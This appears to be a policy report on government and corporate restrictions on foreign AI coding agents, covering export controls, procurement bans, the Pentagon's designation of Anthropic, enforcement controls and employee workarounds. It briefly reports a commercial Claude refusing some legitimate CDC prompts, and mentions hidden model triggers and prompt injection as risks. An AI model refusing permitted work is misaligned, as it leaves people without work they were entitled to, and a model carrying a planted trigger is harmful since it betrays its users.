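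On October 16 the Chinese government published a narrower proposal, draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to a hosted model. They would also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

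China would ban some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a state media report, says these include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. Few foreign companies would have been using such systems.

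Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). Public consultation closed on November 15, and China appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

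The draft is awkward for foreign buyers that worry about confidentiality. A German manufacturer could keep sending its code to DeepSeek's servers without any Chinese export licence. If it wanted to keep its code in-house by running a future restricted model on its own machines, the developer might need a licence first. The burden may be light, because the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. But a licensing system would let Beijing refuse licences later, which would stop new versions from reaching foreign users. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft appeared, advised against assuming that every future Chinese release would stay open, and that advice still looks sound.

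### The European "kill switch" reaction

The June order applied equally to allies and rivals. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it reinforced the EU's need for AI sovereignty, meaning the capacity to build and run AI without another country's permission.

The phrase describes the effect on European users fairly well. But the US government only had to write to a company, which complied within hours. The government needed no special technical mechanism, and it did not single out Europe.

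The EU was already planning to expand its own computing capacity before the June order, which strengthened the case for doing so. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. Its *AI Continent Action Plan*, published that April, proposed up to five of them and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

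More computing centres would not have restored access to Fable in June, because Europe would still have needed a model to run on them. A European company could use a model from a European developer such as France's Mistral, or a Chinese open-weight model, though the Chinese model would involve a different foreign government. The centres will probably run mostly on American-designed chips, which the United States can also restrict.

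### What a cut-off would cost

A company deciding whether to ban a foreign agent can compare the cost of losing it unexpectedly with the cost of giving it up now. The expected yearly loss from cut-offs is:

yearly chance of a cut-off × working days lost × developers × daily cost per developer × share of output lost

A hypothetical company has 1,000 developers who each cost $800 a day. If it has a 20% chance each year of a cut-off like the one in June, lasting 12 working days, and its developers lose 30% of their output during that time, its expected loss is 0.2 × 12 × 1,000 × $800 × 0.3, or $576,000 a year.

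If a ban lowered the same developers' output by 5% because the permitted tools are worse, it would cost 0.05 × 230 × 1,000 × $800, or $9.2 million, over a year of 230 working days. That is about 16 times the cost of the risk the ban would remove.

The number of developers and their daily cost are the same for both options, so they don't affect which is cheaper. Cut-offs account for 0.72 lost days per developer a year, compared with 11.5 for the ban. The other inputs are guesses, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the 20% properly. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

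| Changed assumption | Yearly cost without a ban | Yearly cost of a ban | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $576,000 | $9.2 million | No ban |
| A cut-off is certain every year | $2.88 million | $9.2 million | No ban |
| Developers can do no work during a cut-off | $1.92 million | $9.2 million | No ban |
| Finding a replacement takes 58 working days (about three months) | $2.78 million | $9.2 million | No ban |
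| Access never returns, and the company spends a full working year without a replacement | $11.04 million | $9.2 million | Ban |
| The ban lowers output by only 0.25% | $576,000 | $460,000 | Ban |
| The ban also removes a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million theft | $10.58 million | $9.2 million | Ban |

A lasting loss of access favours a ban only if the company is very slow to adapt. With the other figures unchanged, developers would have to lose 30% of their output for about 192 working days, or ten months, before the two losses were equal. Most companies could switch sooner to the tool they would have used under the ban. They would then bear the 5% penalty as well, but only from the cut-off onward. The exceptions are companies whose systems work with only one agent or whose staff can no longer do the work without an agent.

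The quality of the permitted alternative matters much more. The break-even point is an output loss of about 0.31%, so a company with an almost equally good domestic tool could ban a foreign one with little loss of output. This helps Alibaba's case, because it had Qoder as an alternative. Alibaba was also giving up access that Anthropic's terms already forbade and that Anthropic could end at any time.

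The basic formula omits theft. To justify the ban in this example, it would have to prevent more than about $8.6 million in expected theft losses each year. A company whose value lies in one secret algorithm might reasonably expect it to. But a replacement agent also sends code to an outside supplier unless the company hosts it, so a ban usually removes only part of the risk. There is too little public evidence to estimate what percentage it removes.

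The harm from a cut-off also depends on when it happens, which an average can hide. This company could probably absorb the $2.88 million it loses in a year with a cut-off, but a team repairing a security hole might not be able to wait 12 days. Governments have a further reason to worry, because one order can affect thousands of companies at once, and no company's calculation includes the effect on the others.

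### Second suppliers and local fallbacks

A ban makes a company work without the better tool every day to avoid an occasional loss of access. If the company prepares a fallback instead, it can keep using the better tool until access is withdrawn.

The cheapest preparation is usually an account with a second supplier. If that reduced the output lost during a cut-off from 30% to 10%, the expected loss in the example would fall from $576,000 to $192,000, so the second account would save money if it cost less than $384 per developer a year. An account that charges by use may cost almost nothing while it is idle. However, the company still has to review the second supplier's data terms, and a second client is another program whose updates could be compromised.

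A backup supplier should face different risks from the main one. Trae could rely on OpenAI and Google as substitutes for Anthropic because only Anthropic had changed its terms. They would give a French bank less protection against another US order, as the limits on GPT-5.6 in June suggest. The bank would be safer with a supplier under another country's law, or a model it can run itself.

A spare account is of little use if the company's work depends on one product. Developers can make their workflows more portable by keeping project instructions in plain files, using automated tests that don't depend on a particular agent, and choosing a client that works with several companies' models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every internal tool that calls a frontier model, directly or indirectly, and to check which model each one falls back on. Tools that automatically adopt the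 newest model need particular attention, since one could have moved a company onto Fable days before the order.

According to the same note, switching models may require its own review, because customer contracts, internal policies or industry rules may not permit the substitute. A company can do that review in advance. It could also have a team use the fallback model for a day every few months, which would reveal missing permissions and give a better estimate of lost output than the 30% assumed here.

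Running an open-weight model locally protects a company against more kinds of cut-off. Once the company has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the developer's government can disable the model remotely. The company's own government could still forbid its use, as US officials have considered doing with Chinese models. And if new releases stop, the local copy will fall behind.

Hardware is the main expense of running a local model. If the model halved the output lost during a cut-off, it would save the example company $288,000 a year, which would cover little of the cost of servers for 1,000 developers. A smaller installation for urgent work may be easier to justify. Companies that already run a local model to keep their code confidential get most of this protection at little extra cost.

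## The laws and orders governments use

Governments wrote most of their rules on foreign AI tools with chatbots and phone apps in mind, so it is often unclear how those rules apply to coding agents. The rules take several legal forms, which differ in who must comply, how much evidence officials need and whether the supplier can object. The table gives an example of each form.

| Instrument and example | Trigger | Evidence required | Who must comply | Exceptions | Appeal |
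|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban: Australia on DeepSeek, 2025 | A senior official finds an unacceptable security risk | Internal risk analysis | Federal bodies | Personal devices and some state-owned corporations | No special route |
| Procurement exclusion: US defence act for 2026 | DeepSeek or its parent developed the AI | None beyond origin | The Pentagon, and contractors on its contracts | Case-by-case waivers | None in the provision |
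| Supply-chain designation: US law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Risk assessment, and a written finding that milder measures would not work | Suppliers for national security systems | Equipment a contractor acquires incidentally | Federal court, unless the Pentagon limits disclosure |
| Transaction control: US Commerce Department | The supplier is under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and the risk is "undue or unacceptable" | Case-by-case finding | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Licences and agreed safeguards | 30 days to respond, then the courts |
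| Data-export rule: China's security assessment | A company sends "important data" abroad | The exporter's own assessment, then the regulator's | Anyone handling such data in China | Data that no authority has classed as important | One reassessment, which is final |
| Order to state-owned firms: China on OpenClaw, 2026 | A supervising body sees a security risk | None published with the notices | Whoever received a notice | Prior approval, in some notices | None known |

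### The first DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and several governments had restricted its products within about two weeks. On January 29, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid both American and Chinese AI tools, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents.

Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, along with several Chinese social media and share-trading apps. New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans apply to state employees and equipment, and private companies there can still use DeepSeek.

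Taiwan's digital ministry also told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators on January 31 not to use DeepSeek. It relied on an existing rule against products that endanger national cyber security, which in practice mostly affects Chinese brands. An agency with no alternative can ask for an exception, but senior security officials must approve it.

Australia's ban followed on February 4, when the head of the Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. The stated reasons were the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data in conflict with Australian law.

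The Czech Republic adopted a more precise rule in July 2025. Its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, published a warning about DeepSeek's products, including its API, and the government banned them in state administration. Companies covered by the country's cyber security law have to address the warning in their risk assessments. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if users could inspect the code and run the model locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

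### DeepSeek in the US defence act

Congress went further for the US military in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The provision gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The same deadline applied to contractors, who may no longer use covered AI to perform a contract with the department.

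The term covers any AI that DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, developed. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical work.

The section is less strict about other Chinese developers. The Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance against AI from companies that are domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, appear on certain US government lists, or are under those countries' influence. Contractors have to stop using such AI only if the Secretary finds a security risk and issues the guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as a ban on systems from all four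 countries, which is broader than the text.

The difference matters for a defence contractor that uses Cursor. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi, which falls outside the mandatory ban. If Cursor had started with a DeepSeek model, the contractor could have broken the law even if every server was in Virginia, because the ban depends on who developed the AI, regardless of where it runs. The ban also covers "successor" AI, but the section does not define how much retraining would make a DeepSeek model count as another developer's.

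The law firm Freshfields advises that contractors must investigate an AI system's origins and ownership. This is difficult if its maker keeps the identity of the base model secret, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2.

There is little public information on how the Pentagon enforces section 1532. In June 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued new procurement rules in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). The covering memo lists the laws that the rules implement, but section 1532 is not among them, and the July revision did not add it. Contractors still have to comply because the ban applies to them directly, but there is no sign in the memos of a standard clause telling them what to check.

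DeepSeek would struggle to challenge the section in court. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it by naming it in a similar ban. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2018, accepting that Congress was trying to protect government networks.

The same defence act separately bans DeepSeek at US intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to develop standards for the ban.

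### Wider procurement rules

Alibaba faces a different exclusion because the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. Under the June rules, the Pentagon may not make, renew or extend contracts with companies on that list. Alibaba sued, and on July 5 a federal court temporarily suspended one consequence of the listing, a ban on Pentagon contracts with companies that hire Alibaba's lobbyists. The Pentagon told contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

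This stops the Pentagon from buying directly from Alibaba, but a contractor could still run Alibaba's published Qwen models on its own servers. From June 2027, another rule will cover goods and services from listed companies that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. That rule exempts components, and it is unclear whether a base model inside another company's coding agent would count as one.

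The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would extend restrictions on Chinese AI to civilian agencies. The bill would give a federal council 60 days to list AI that foreign adversaries produce or develop. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the stated concern was the storage of American users' data in China.

Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes the bill as restricting agencies' use of this AI, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. The operative clause in the House text published by the U.S. Congress is weaker. It would require agency heads to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" AI provided by a listed entity, so they could still decide to keep it. The clause also leaves a gap when a model's developer is not the company that provides it. For example, Moonshot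 developed Kimi, but a US company such as Fireworks AI provides it to its own customers.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in June 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* lists the House version as under deliberation. The next defence act could also change the rules. The research organisation LawAI notes that drafts for fiscal year 2027 contain provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities.

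Civilian contracts may eventually include a clause on where AI systems come from. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, proposed limiting contractors to "American AI systems". Cursor's Composer 2.5 would be hard to classify under that rule because it is an American product with a Chinese base model.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

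In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied the label to an American company, according to Quartz (2026).

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

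Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and sell to the military, so the announcement could have stopped them from offering Claude to any customer.

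The formal letters relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers sabotage or subversion of national security systems by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

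In the four-page memo it published as its justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

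The government had better evidence that Anthropic's restrictions might interfere with its work. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for any exception to the two limits. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

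On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under section 3252 and the Constitution. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties and failed to meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She also cited an email that the official who wrote the memo sent to Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

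The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" as operating or controlling something skilfully, with no hostile motive required, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading would make a contractor a supply-chain risk if it was willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considered unreasonable. Many software licences contain limits.

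The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, defends the broad reading in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. A critic of the designation, writing in Lawfare, agreed that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability but thought Hegseth had gone beyond the law.

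At the May hearing, two of the judges had also worried that Claude might behave unpredictably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every large language model, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

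For now, the two rulings mean that defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere. This is roughly the situation that MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described in April after earlier split decisions. A developer at such a company would have to avoid Claude Code and the Claude models in Copilot on a Pentagon project, but could use them on work for a commercial customer.

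### Controls on transactions and data exports

Procurement rules mostly affect governments and their suppliers, but the Commerce Department can also prohibit private companies from buying technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. In June 2024 it used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky's software in the United States and, after a transition period, updates to existing copies. A similar order could cover a Chinese coding agent's client, its hosted model or both. Commerce has considered action against Chinese AI companies, but there is no sign that it has banned a model this way. In March 2025 its bureaus told their staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices.

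Rules on sending data abroad often don't cover source code. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has restricted transfers of government-related data and large sets of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. These restrictions would normally cover the health records of more than 10,000 Americans, but not a trading algorithm that contains no personal data, even though its owner might consider it far more valuable.

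European privacy law has a similar limit because it protects only personal data. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek from their German app stores because the company had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's. The regulator did not have to show that the Chinese state had taken any data, because DeepSeek had to prove that its transfers were lawful.

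DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 at the recommendation of the country's data regulator. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, and the contents of prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, changed its privacy policy and resumed downloads that month. Several South Korean ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their computers.

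China's Data Security Law covers a wider range of information. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. This category can include technical and industrial data. A developer in Shanghai who uses a model on a US server is sending data abroad, but under rules from March 2024, the employer doesn't have to treat code as important data unless an authority has told it to or has publicly classified the code that way.

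### China's rules for its own institutions

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, to undergo a security review when they buy technology that may affect national security. In May 2023, regulators used a review to stop these operators from buying products from the US chipmaker Micron, citing serious security problems but publishing no technical evidence. The same procedure could apply to a foreign coding agent without any new law.

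China also has a long-running programme, known as *xinchuang*, to replace foreign technology in government and state-owned companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a 2022 directive called Document 79 told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Authorities have not published the directive. The programme aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in general, so it does not require officials to show that a particular foreign product is unsafe. An official alert about Claude Code is therefore only one reason a state-owned bank might avoid it.

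The limits on OpenClaw in March 2026 had a different basis. OpenClaw is an open-source agent started by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine, works with many companies' models and can send messages, edit files and run commands. It does more than a coding agent but needs similar access.

Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some told staff to report existing copies for checks and possible removal, and others allowed use with approval. Chinese security bodies had publicly warned about prompt injection, malicious add-ons and installations that outsiders could reach over the internet.

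Foreign origin does not explain these limits well. A bank could run OpenClaw on its own computer with a Chinese model and still have the same security problems. Local authorities in Shenzhen and Wuxi also proposed subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw, which suggests that officials did not object to it mainly because it was foreign.

### What the rules cover

| Rule | Names coding agents? | Foreign open-weight model run locally | Foreign model inside a domestic product |
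|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, section 1532 | No | Banned in Pentagon work if DeepSeek or High Flyer developed it | Same test, but unclear for heavily retrained models |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | No | Unclear, because the clause depends on who provides the AI | Unclear for the same reason |
| US state device bans on DeepSeek | No | Usually not addressed | Usually not addressed |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | No, but it covers Claude Code | Does not arise, since Anthropic publishes no Claude weights | Claude is barred in Pentagon work whoever sells the product |
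| Australia | No | Unclear whether weights are a DeepSeek "product" | Not addressed |
| Taiwan | No | Probably banned for agencies, since the general rule includes software | Unclear |
| South Korea's action on the DeepSeek app | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| Czech Republic | No | Allowed on NÚKIB's conditions | Banned if the product uses DeepSeek's API |
| India's finance ministry | No | Probably covered on office devices | Covered, because origin does not matter |
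| Russia | No | Depends on whether the model counts as foreign software | Depends on whether Russia registers the product as domestic |
| China's notices on OpenClaw | No, they name a general-purpose agent | Covered if OpenClaw runs it | Unclear for Chinese products based on OpenClaw |
| China's replacement programme | No | Unclear | Depends on which products authorities approve |

The Russian entry refers to a 2022 presidential decree. From January 2025 it prohibited state bodies and many state-controlled companies from using foreign software on their most important critical infrastructure. The decree applies to software from every foreign country, so it covers Chinese coding agents as well as American ones.

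The Chinese ministry's alert named a coding agent, Claude Code, but it was advice about particular versions, not a ban. The other rules cover coding agents under broader terms such as "artificial intelligence", "software" or "products". These terms usually work when a foreign company supplies the whole tool under its own name, but they work less well for a product like Cursor.

A rule based on the model's developer closes that gap but creates a different problem. Under section 1532, a contractor needs a waiver to run DeepSeek offline for Pentagon work. Unless the Secretary has issued guidance, the contractor can send the same code to Moonshot's servers in China without a waiver, though other confidentiality rules might prevent this.

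### The evidence and the case for precaution

South Korea's findings are the strongest published evidence behind any of the DeepSeek restrictions, because the regulator identified what data the company had sent and who had received it. The first governments to act had less evidence. DeepSeek's policy disclosed that it stored data in China, and in late January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to the internet. CAISI's tests of how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek agents came eight months later, so they cannot have motivated those first bans, though they can support keeping them.

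Section 1532 contains no findings about DeepSeek. Congress may have relied on classified briefings, but a contractor cannot tell from the text whether the concern is data collection, hidden triggers or dependence on China. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was also weakly supported, but the company could challenge it in court and show that some of the Pentagon's technical claims were wrong.

Supporters of precautionary bans would deny that they act on origin alone. A supplier's home country determines which government can give it secret orders, as Australia recognised when it referred to foreign demands for data. Testing a product cannot rule out a later order. Supporters can also point out that an agency can lift an unnecessary ban but cannot get stolen code back. If the agency has other good tools, it gives up little by keeping the ban while it waits for better evidence.

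This is a good argument for keeping DeepSeek's hosted service off government devices. It is much weaker for a model that an agency runs on its own disconnected servers, because the developer receives no data and cannot change the model remotely. Anthropic cited a similar lack of access to defend itself in California. The main remaining danger is that a government could plant a hidden trigger in the model, though there is no public example of this.

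A supporter of section 1532 could answer that the Pentagon has more to lose from such a trigger than almost anyone and has no reliable way to find one. That may be enough to justify a ban for weapons software. A ban is harder to defend for a contractor's low-risk internal tools, where ordinary code review and testing would catch many flaws and the rest would do less harm. The Secretary could waive the ban for these tools, but only after deciding that one of the listed purposes makes the model necessary.

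## How firms enforce restrictions and how employees get around them

A company that bans a coding agent still has to find out whether its developers have stopped using it, as does a defence contractor that must keep DeepSeek out of its Pentagon work. Most available controls are older than coding agents, and each covers only part of the path from a developer's keyboard to the model.

### Five controls and what they miss

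Suppose a company bans Claude Code, and one of its developers already has the client on a company laptop.

The company will probably start with a list of approved software. Alibaba instead added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software. A list of approved software is only guidance for staff unless the laptop's operating system enforces it by refusing to start any other program and recording the attempt. That would stop the developer's copy of Claude Code, but many agents aren't separate programs. The two extensions that Koi Security caught copying files ran inside Microsoft's VS Code, so a company that approves the editor needs a second list for its extensions. Lists also go out of date, and an entry for "Cursor" may not match the product under its new name, Grok Build.

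The next step is to remove the client with device-management software, which lists the programs on each company machine and can delete them. The software also counts the copies that existed before the ban, which later helps the company judge whether the ban worked. But deleting the client leaves the developer's account and keys working and doesn't affect home computers. It may also leave behind the settings files in which Claude Code can save passwords.

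Network blocking can catch a copy that removal missed. The company's firewall refuses connections to Anthropic's servers and logs each attempt, including attempts from a browser. But it filters requests by destination, so it misses requests to Claude that go through GitHub Copilot or through a reseller's relay at an address the company probably doesn't know. Blocking every unfamiliar address would also block new sites that developers regularly need. The firewall can't block or log traffic that a laptop sends over a home connection, unless the company routes that traffic through its own network.

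A gateway is a company-run server that all permitted model requests must pass through. It checks who sent each request, records the prompt and response, and forwards the request to an approved model. It can also remove passwords before forwarding the request. Of the five controls, only the gateway directly records the code that developers send to a model.

The same access makes a gateway worth attacking. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that any such intermediary holds the whole exchange, including every tool's input and output, in readable form while it handles a request. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, which companies use to build gateways, and the code could read every request and response on affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A gateway also misses any request that a developer sends another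 way, so firms need network blocking as well.

Finally, a company can allow an agent only for certain code or certain staff. If it sets limits by repository, it can permit any agent on its public website's code and none on a trading algorithm. These limits fail if a developer copies code from one project to another. They also fail if an agent working in a permitted folder can read a forbidden one next to it, so the company has to set the agent account's permissions to match the rule. Limits by role are easier to enforce, because the company can withdraw the licences of everyone outside the permitted group, but they don't control how people in that group use the agent.

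None of these controls stops a developer from photographing the screen with a phone and asking a chatbot about the picture, though this exposes far less code than an agent working through a repository does.

### Restrictions at Microsoft and Goldman Sachs

Microsoft bars its employees from using DeepSeek's app. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the reasons were the risks of data going back to China and of content resembling Chinese propaganda, Alper reported for Reuters. Microsoft also keeps the app out of its app store.

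Yet Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on Azure, its cloud service, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Microsoft bans its employees from using Chinese DeepSeek chatbot* notes. That is consistent with Microsoft's concern about data, because requests to the Azure version go to Microsoft, but less consistent with its concern about propaganda, which could come from the model itself. Smith said Microsoft had altered the model to deal with harmful effects, but outsiders can't tell from this how much of the problem remained. His statement about the ban concerned a chat app, and he didn't say how Microsoft enforces the rule.

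Goldman Sachs, by contrast, is an American bank that restricted American tools. Bloomberg reported on November 2, 2026 that internal guidance updated in October reserved Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for engineers. According to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which retells the Bloomberg report, the change followed a review of productivity and risk. Traders and bankers lost access, but "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept it.

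The traders had been using the agents for work such as monitoring clients' trading flows and modelling market moves. In July the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI system) by non-technical staff, who passed the results to engineers to improve. Goldman has about 12,000 engineers among roughly 47,000 employees, so under the new rule at most a little over a quarter of the workforce can still use the tools, unless many strats aren't counted as engineers.

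Security concerns could plausibly justify drawing the line there. An engineer's code usually goes through review and testing before it reaches anything important, while a trader might run a script immediately on a machine that holds client information. But Goldman has not said publicly which risk concerned it, and KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a German report, calls the justification thin. It adds that the affected teams have no internal replacement for now and are working more slowly. They can still use the bank's general AI assistant, which is not a coding agent.

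Distrust of Anthropic is an unlikely explanation. Goldman was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's share offering at the time, and the bank's engineers run Claude-based agents for trade accounting.

Goldman's restriction on Claude Code affected traders in New York because of their job title, but the bank had restricted Claude once before because of an office's location. In April it removed Anthropic's models from the internal AI platform for its bankers in Hong Kong. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says* cites a Financial Times report that the bank had consulted Anthropic and decided to interpret its contract strictly. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available there. JPMorgan took a similar step against Claude in June.

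### Companies that moved staff to their own product

Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025 and began cancelling most of the licences about five months later. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that the division responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365 had until late June to switch to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own command-line agent. Microsoft described the move as consolidation, but sources also cited savings before the end of the financial year. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) also treats the cancellations as a cost issue. Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features and had been less popular with staff.

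Amazon tried something similar and then partly reversed it. In a November 2025 memo, it told engineers that it would keep supporting the outside tools they already used but did not plan to add more, and steered them towards its own product, Kiro (Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025)). TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that teams needed formal approval to use an outside agent on production code or live products. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud, and one employee asked why customers should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

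About six months after the memo, Amazon announced that employees could use Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex to follow a week later. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that both run through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. This gave engineers the tools they wanted while Amazon kept control of how their requests reached the models. Few employers have a cloud business, but they can get some of the same benefit from a gateway and a business contract.

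ByteDance's security department told staff in May 2025 that the company would phase out third-party AI coding tools, including Cursor and Windsurf, from June 30 because of possible data leaks. Staff were to use ByteDance's own Trae instead, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025). The stated policy covered third-party tools from any country. A year later, The Decoder listed ByteDance among the companies reportedly accessing Claude Code despite Anthropic's restrictions.

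Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes strict limits on the use of Claude Code and Codex in Meta's applied AI engineering division, which was building replacements for them. One memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the outside models' output got into Meta's training data and caused a dispute with its partners. A firewall would do little to keep that output out of the training data, because the engineers were allowed to use the tools.

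### Use that continues after a ban

Anthropic has never officially offered Claude in mainland China, but many developers there use it anyway. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Hangzhou and Shanghai and reported in January 2026 that none used a Chinese coding tool, according to *Claude Code's Future in China?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Academics and engineers at several Chinese tech companies also told WIRED that they preferred Claude for coding (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*).

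These accounts come from conversations rather than counts of users. Wang acknowledged that there may be some confirmation bias, and a visiting reporter is more likely to meet enthusiasts. But the accounts agree with each other and are consistent with Anthropic's repeated efforts to block such users.

Some employers seem to have tolerated these workarounds. Ding translates a widely read post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu by a pseudonymous user called Morgan, who wrote that big Chinese companies left employees to find their own access to Claude Code and sometimes even reimbursed them. The post names no company that paid. If the description is right, employees at these companies could use Claude Code because management chose not to apply technical controls, not because the controls failed.

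Morgan expected every mainstream Chinese tech company to follow Alibaba's ban by the next Monday. Ding found that this did not happen.

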